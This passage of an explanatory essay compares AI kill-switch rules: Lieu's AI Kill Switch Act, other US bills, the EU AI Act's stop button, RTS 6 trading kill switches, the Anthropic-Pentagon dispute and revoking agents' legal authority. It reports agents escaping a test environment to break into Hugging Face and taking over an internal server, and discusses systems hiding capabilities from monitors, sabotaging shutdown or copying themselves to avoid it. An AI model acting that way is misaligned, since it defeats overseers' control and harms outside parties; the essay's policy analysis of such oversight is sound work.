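The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is much more specific. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in late July. It would apply to a company that meets three conditions:

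- It operates an AI system that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, or a product that contains one.
- It offers that technology to others, for example as an online service.
- It earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous year.

The shop with the refund agent wouldn't qualify, but its model provider might. If it did, the provider would have to be able to stop the model from producing output, cut off users' access, suspend a single account, and shut the system down. If the refund agent went wrong, the provider could suspend the shop's account without affecting its other customers.

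The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. First, the Secretary would have to determine that one of four things had happened:

- Something sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system did something unintended that killed at least ten people or caused at least $100 million in economic damage.
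- The system hid a capability, intention or action from a monitor or a shutdown control.
- The system pursued a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

The second trigger is easy to measure, but it applies only after deaths or losses have occurred. The fourth could apply much earlier, but it is very broad. The bill gives serious examples, such as a system gaining access to its own weights, without limiting the definition to them, so an agent that deleted the wrong emails might technically qualify.

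All four triggers exclude "red-teaming or other structured testing". This could be a serious gap, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a structured test. The government could argue that the exclusion doesn't apply, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment and the agents had left theirs. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could argue that the test was still excluded. The bill also describes companies by the technology they offer to others, while most of the activity came from a model that OpenAI didn't plan to release. The surviving draft is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed its part in the intrusion, which may explain the poor fit.

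The bill requires each order to be proportionate, but it only tells the Secretary to consider a graduated system when writing the rules. An official could therefore order a full shutdown first if that seemed proportionate. This differs from Lieu's own summary in *AI is already too powerful* (Lieu, 2026), which says that the government would restrict a system first and shut it down only when nothing less would work.

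### Deadlines, penalties and appeals in Lieu's bill

The bill sets no time limit in minutes or hours for stopping a model. After an order, the company must preserve the model's weights and records, warn users where it can, and confirm that it has complied, all "as soon as practicable". The department must then check compliance by audit, inspection or similar means. The bill doesn't require companies to rehearse a shutdown, so a company might not fully test its switch until a real emergency.

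A company that ignored an order could face a fine of up to $20 million a day. For a company that earns $500 million a year from its models, that is about 15 times its daily revenue. For one that earns $50 billion, it is only about 15% of daily revenue, so paying the fine could cost less than a complete shutdown. The government could also ask a court to intervene, which would probably worry the larger company more than the fine.

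Under another provision, a violation caused by a technical defect doesn't count if the company fixes the defect within 30 days of discovering it. This is reasonable for a missing form but less so for a kill switch. If a switch failed in an emergency and the company had it working again two weeks later, then on a plain reading the company would have broken no rule.

The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the Secretary would have five days to answer. If the Secretary didn't answer in that time, the request would count as refused. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. Asking for reconsideration wouldn't suspend the order, so a mistaken shutdown could last a week before the company received a first answer. But suspending the order automatically would be worse, because any company could then postpone an emergency stop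 by filing a petition.

### Other bills in Congress

Representative Tom Kean Jr., a Republican, introduced the AI Emergency Button Act on 24 September, according to McEachran's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* (2026). Senator John Kennedy has a bill with the same name. He had already tried and failed to advance it by unanimous consent, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). A single senator's objection blocks that shortcut but doesn't defeat the bill.

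Feldgoise and colleagues list Kean's bill and Senate bill 5417, which is probably Kennedy's, among the proposals to require AI kill switches. Neither has become law, and both, like Lieu's bill, will lapse if they don't pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

Members of Congress are still adding proposals. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* covers the outline of a SAFE AI Act, released on 19 November. The act would let the government stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger" and would let states adopt stronger rules. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, Senate negotiators have drafted a bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models but would override state AI laws. If that bill passed, California might never be able to use its own kill switch.

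### The EU's stop button for high-risk AI

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to design them for human oversight. The person overseeing a system must be able to bring it to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or a similar procedure. This requirement resembles the controlled stop for industrial machines.

The company using an AI system controls its stop button and must assign oversight to someone with the training and authority to do it. Article 14 of the EU AI Act leaves the decision to stop the system to that person's judgement. National regulators can separately order a company to correct, withdraw or recall a dangerous system, but this is much slower, with a deadline of at most 15 working days.

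A system counts as "high-risk" mainly because of its purpose, such as choosing job applicants, assessing credit or running critical infrastructure. An ordinary refund agent probably doesn't qualify, no matter how much money it can pay out.

The EU has postponed Article 14, which was due to apply from 2 August 2026. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used for the purposes listed in the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into certain products that have their own EU safety rules, such as toys.

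### A kill switch that traders must already have

EU investment firms that trade by algorithm must follow technical standards known as RTS 6. Article 12 requires each firm to have a kill switch that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at any or all of its connected trading venues. The firm must also be able to tell which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order. Its compliance staff must always have access to the kill switch or be able to reach someone who does.

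This is easier than shutting down an AI system in general, partly because nobody has to find a running program or determine its purpose. An unexecuted order is precisely defined and sits at a venue known to the firm. Cancelling it prevents the trade entirely, and staff can check the result by looking for orders that remain open. Venues keep their own records and must also be able to cancel a firm's orders, for instance after a regulator suspends the firm.

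The kill switch can't undo completed trades, which caused most of the damage at Knight Capital. It would have removed only the orders still waiting. Another article of RTS 6 addresses this by limiting how many times a strategy can run. At the limit, the system switches off until a designated employee turns it back on.

A law for payment agents could copy this narrow approach. Each pending refund would have to identify the agent that requested it, and the payment company would have to be able to cancel everything pending from that agent. The rule wouldn't help with an agent breaking into other companies' servers, because no intermediary holds a list of its next actions.

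| | California's recommendations | Lieu's bill | EU AI Act, Article 14 | RTS 6, Article 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must build the stop | Developers of large AI systems | Companies that meet the cost and revenue thresholds | Suppliers of high-risk systems | Firms that trade by algorithm |
| Who may order it | The state, if the company refuses to act | Secretary of Homeland Security | The person assigned to oversee the system | The firm |
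| Trigger | An emergency | One of four kinds of incident | That person's judgement | An emergency, as the firm sees it |
| Speed | Immediate | No fixed limit | No fixed limit | Immediate |
| Testing | Demonstration and independent verification | Government check after an order | Assessment before sale | Annual self-assessment of trading systems |
| Appeal | For the legislature to decide | Secretary within 48 hours, court within 60 days | Not needed, since the user company stops its own system | Not needed, since the firm stops its own orders |
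| Status in December 2026 | Not yet a bill | Not passed | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | In force |

### Why governments might need the power

A company that stops its own model loses revenue and may lose ground to competitors, while much of the harm from waiting may fall on other people. The company can also misjudge the danger. In June, OpenAI's on-call staff looked into an alert and mistakenly advised that the test could continue. A government official might have misjudged the same alert, but wouldn't have had a product schedule to protect.

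An incident can also involve more than one company. Hugging Face could cut off the intruders but didn't know that OpenAI was running them, and OpenAI didn't know they were inside Hugging Face. A government office that received reports from both companies could have linked them, if the reports had arrived in time.

The reporting deadline makes a large difference here. Lieu's bill would give companies 15 days after they learn of an incident, while California's report recommends cutting the state's current deadline from 15 days to 48 hours. OpenAI discovered on 5 July that agents had taken over one of its internal servers. If that had counted as a reportable incident, a 48-hour deadline would have expired on 7 July, two days before the first recorded action at Hugging Face. A 15-day deadline would have expired on 20 July, a week after the last recorded action there. Someone in the office would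 still have had to see why the report mattered, which OpenAI's own managers had failed to do.

Lieu's best argument is that the government already shuts models down but has no procedure for doing so. On 12 June, the Commerce Department issued an export-control directive after concluding that the safeguards on Anthropic's two most powerful models were too weak to prevent catastrophic hacking. The directive led to the 18-day worldwide outage that month. Officials had no published threshold for acting and no milder step to try first. A law that set limits and allowed appeals could be preferable to another improvised order, even for someone who distrusts government shutdowns.

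Lieu also cites polling in which 86% of voters want companies to maintain the ability to shut down their models. The result gives little evidence of whether voters want the Secretary of Homeland Security to control that ability.

### Objections to a government switch

The June outage is also evidence against broad orders, because it affected every customer of the two models. McEachran warns that a government kill switch could disrupt work around the world and that businesses need a plan for it. Customer service can usually wait a few hours, but a hospital or power company that relies on a model in its daily operations might not be able to. Lieu's bill requires the Secretary to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and whether users could be moved to an older model or a backup.

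Officials can also be wrong about the facts, particularly early in an incident. Bureau of AI complains that "emergency" and "serious and immediate danger" are matters of judgement, so whoever holds the power will have to interpret them under pressure. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* found no clear thresholds in the industry's own safety frameworks for when a loss of control should lead to an emergency response.

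Even a correct order works only if the company's engineers carry it out. DW notes that Lieu's bill would still rely on the cooperation of private companies. The government could fine a company or take it to court, but neither would stop a model immediately.

An order to a developer doesn't reach copies of a model that other people hold. Once a company has published a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run them, so a shutdown would require thousands of separate owners to comply. Lieu's bill would cover almost none of them because few earn $500 million from the model. An order could work for closed models, whose weights stay with the developer, and Lieu has mostly defended the bill by pointing to hacks by such models. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* raises the possibility that a model could copy itself elsewhere to avoid a shutdown, which would put even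 a closed model out of its developer's reach.

A switch in the hardware might stop those copies. Axios describes a 2024 proposal by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, for AI chips that run only with a valid licence. Withdrawing the licence would stop whatever the chip was running, whoever owned the weights. But existing versions of the technology would need much better protection against tampering, and the countries with access to advanced chips would have to agree to use the technology. Chips already sold without the feature would keep working.

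A government could also misuse a shutdown power for political ends, by shutting down the product of a company that had criticised it and citing national security. Lieu's bill offers some protection through the report to Congress and the court review. The consultation is weaker protection because all three officials serve the same president.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A dispute between Anthropic and the US government gives some basis to the fear of political misuse, but also raises the opposite worry, that an AI supplier has too much power over its customers. Anthropic wanted assurances that the US military wouldn't use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

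The government argued, among other things, that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation if it disapproved of what the military was doing. In March, an Anthropic executive denied this in a court filing, saying the company had no remote kill switch for the military's systems and couldn't change the model there without approval.

The courts have disagreed about the two designations, which rest on different laws. In August, a federal court in California ruled that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

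The ruling is hard to reconcile with the kill-switch bills. Lieu's bill would require a large AI company to be able to end any user's access. It exempts only technology offered for personal, academic or non-commercial use, and does not exclude the military. One law could therefore require the Pentagon's suppliers to keep a kill switch while another lets the government treat their control as a danger.

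A customer can avoid the supplier's kill switch by running its own copy of the model on its own machines. The customer then also controls updates, so the supplier can't secretly change the model's behaviour. But neither the supplier nor an official who gives it orders can stop that copy. For a military system, the customer should probably control the kill switch, and Congress could write an exemption that makes the customer responsible for building and testing one.

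The shop has less bargaining power, and its provider has good reasons to want the ability to block customers that misuse a model. The shop could still ask for a contract that states when the provider may cut it off and how much notice it will give of non-urgent changes. It should also prepare for an outage, for example by training staff to handle refunds manually. Switching automatically to another company's model would keep the service running, but it would also keep a faulty agent running after the first provider had stopped it.

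### Ending an agent's legal authority

A company can also revoke an agent's legal authority by announcing that, from then on, the program no longer acts for it. When a business lets a person or a program deal with others on its behalf, the business is normally responsible for what they agree to. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 Canadian case in which Air Canada argued that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The tribunal rejected that argument.

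Suppose the shop's agent can also buy packaging. At 10:00 the shop tells its usual supplier that the agent may no longer place orders. At 10:05 the agent orders $2,000 worth of boxes. The supplier knew the agent's authority had ended, so it generally couldn't make the shop pay. But the program is still running and can still send orders, because the notice didn't affect its harness, tokens or network connection.

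The agent might then order the same boxes from a second supplier that the shop forgot to notify. That supplier could reasonably believe the agent still had permission, and might be able to enforce the order under apparent authority. Legal revocation, much like revoking a token, therefore depends on notice reaching others. It protects the shop only against parties who received the notice or should have known.

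Even after revocation, the shop remains responsible for what the agent did before 10:00. If the shop knew that the program was still running and could have stopped it, an injured outsider might sue for negligence regardless of the notice's wording. Stopping the program doesn't end liability for past harm. California sued OpenAI on 16 November over agents' attacks, including those on Hugging Face by agents that OpenAI had shut down in July.

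Blycha and colleagues want to combine the legal and technical steps. They argue that the protocols connecting agents can show that an agent had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly gave it that authority. In their design, an independent registry ties every agent to a person or company, and software checks the agent's legal terms each time it acts. If the shop withdrew the agent's authority in the registry, the check could block the 10:05 order before it reached either supplier.

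That would mean legally revoking the agent's authority also blocks its transactions, but only those that pass through the check. Blycha and colleagues say that people outside the system are one of its limits and that it still needs testing in practice. Until suppliers and payment companies adopt something like it, the shop itself has to tell everyone the agent deals with that its authority has ended, and cut off the agent's access.
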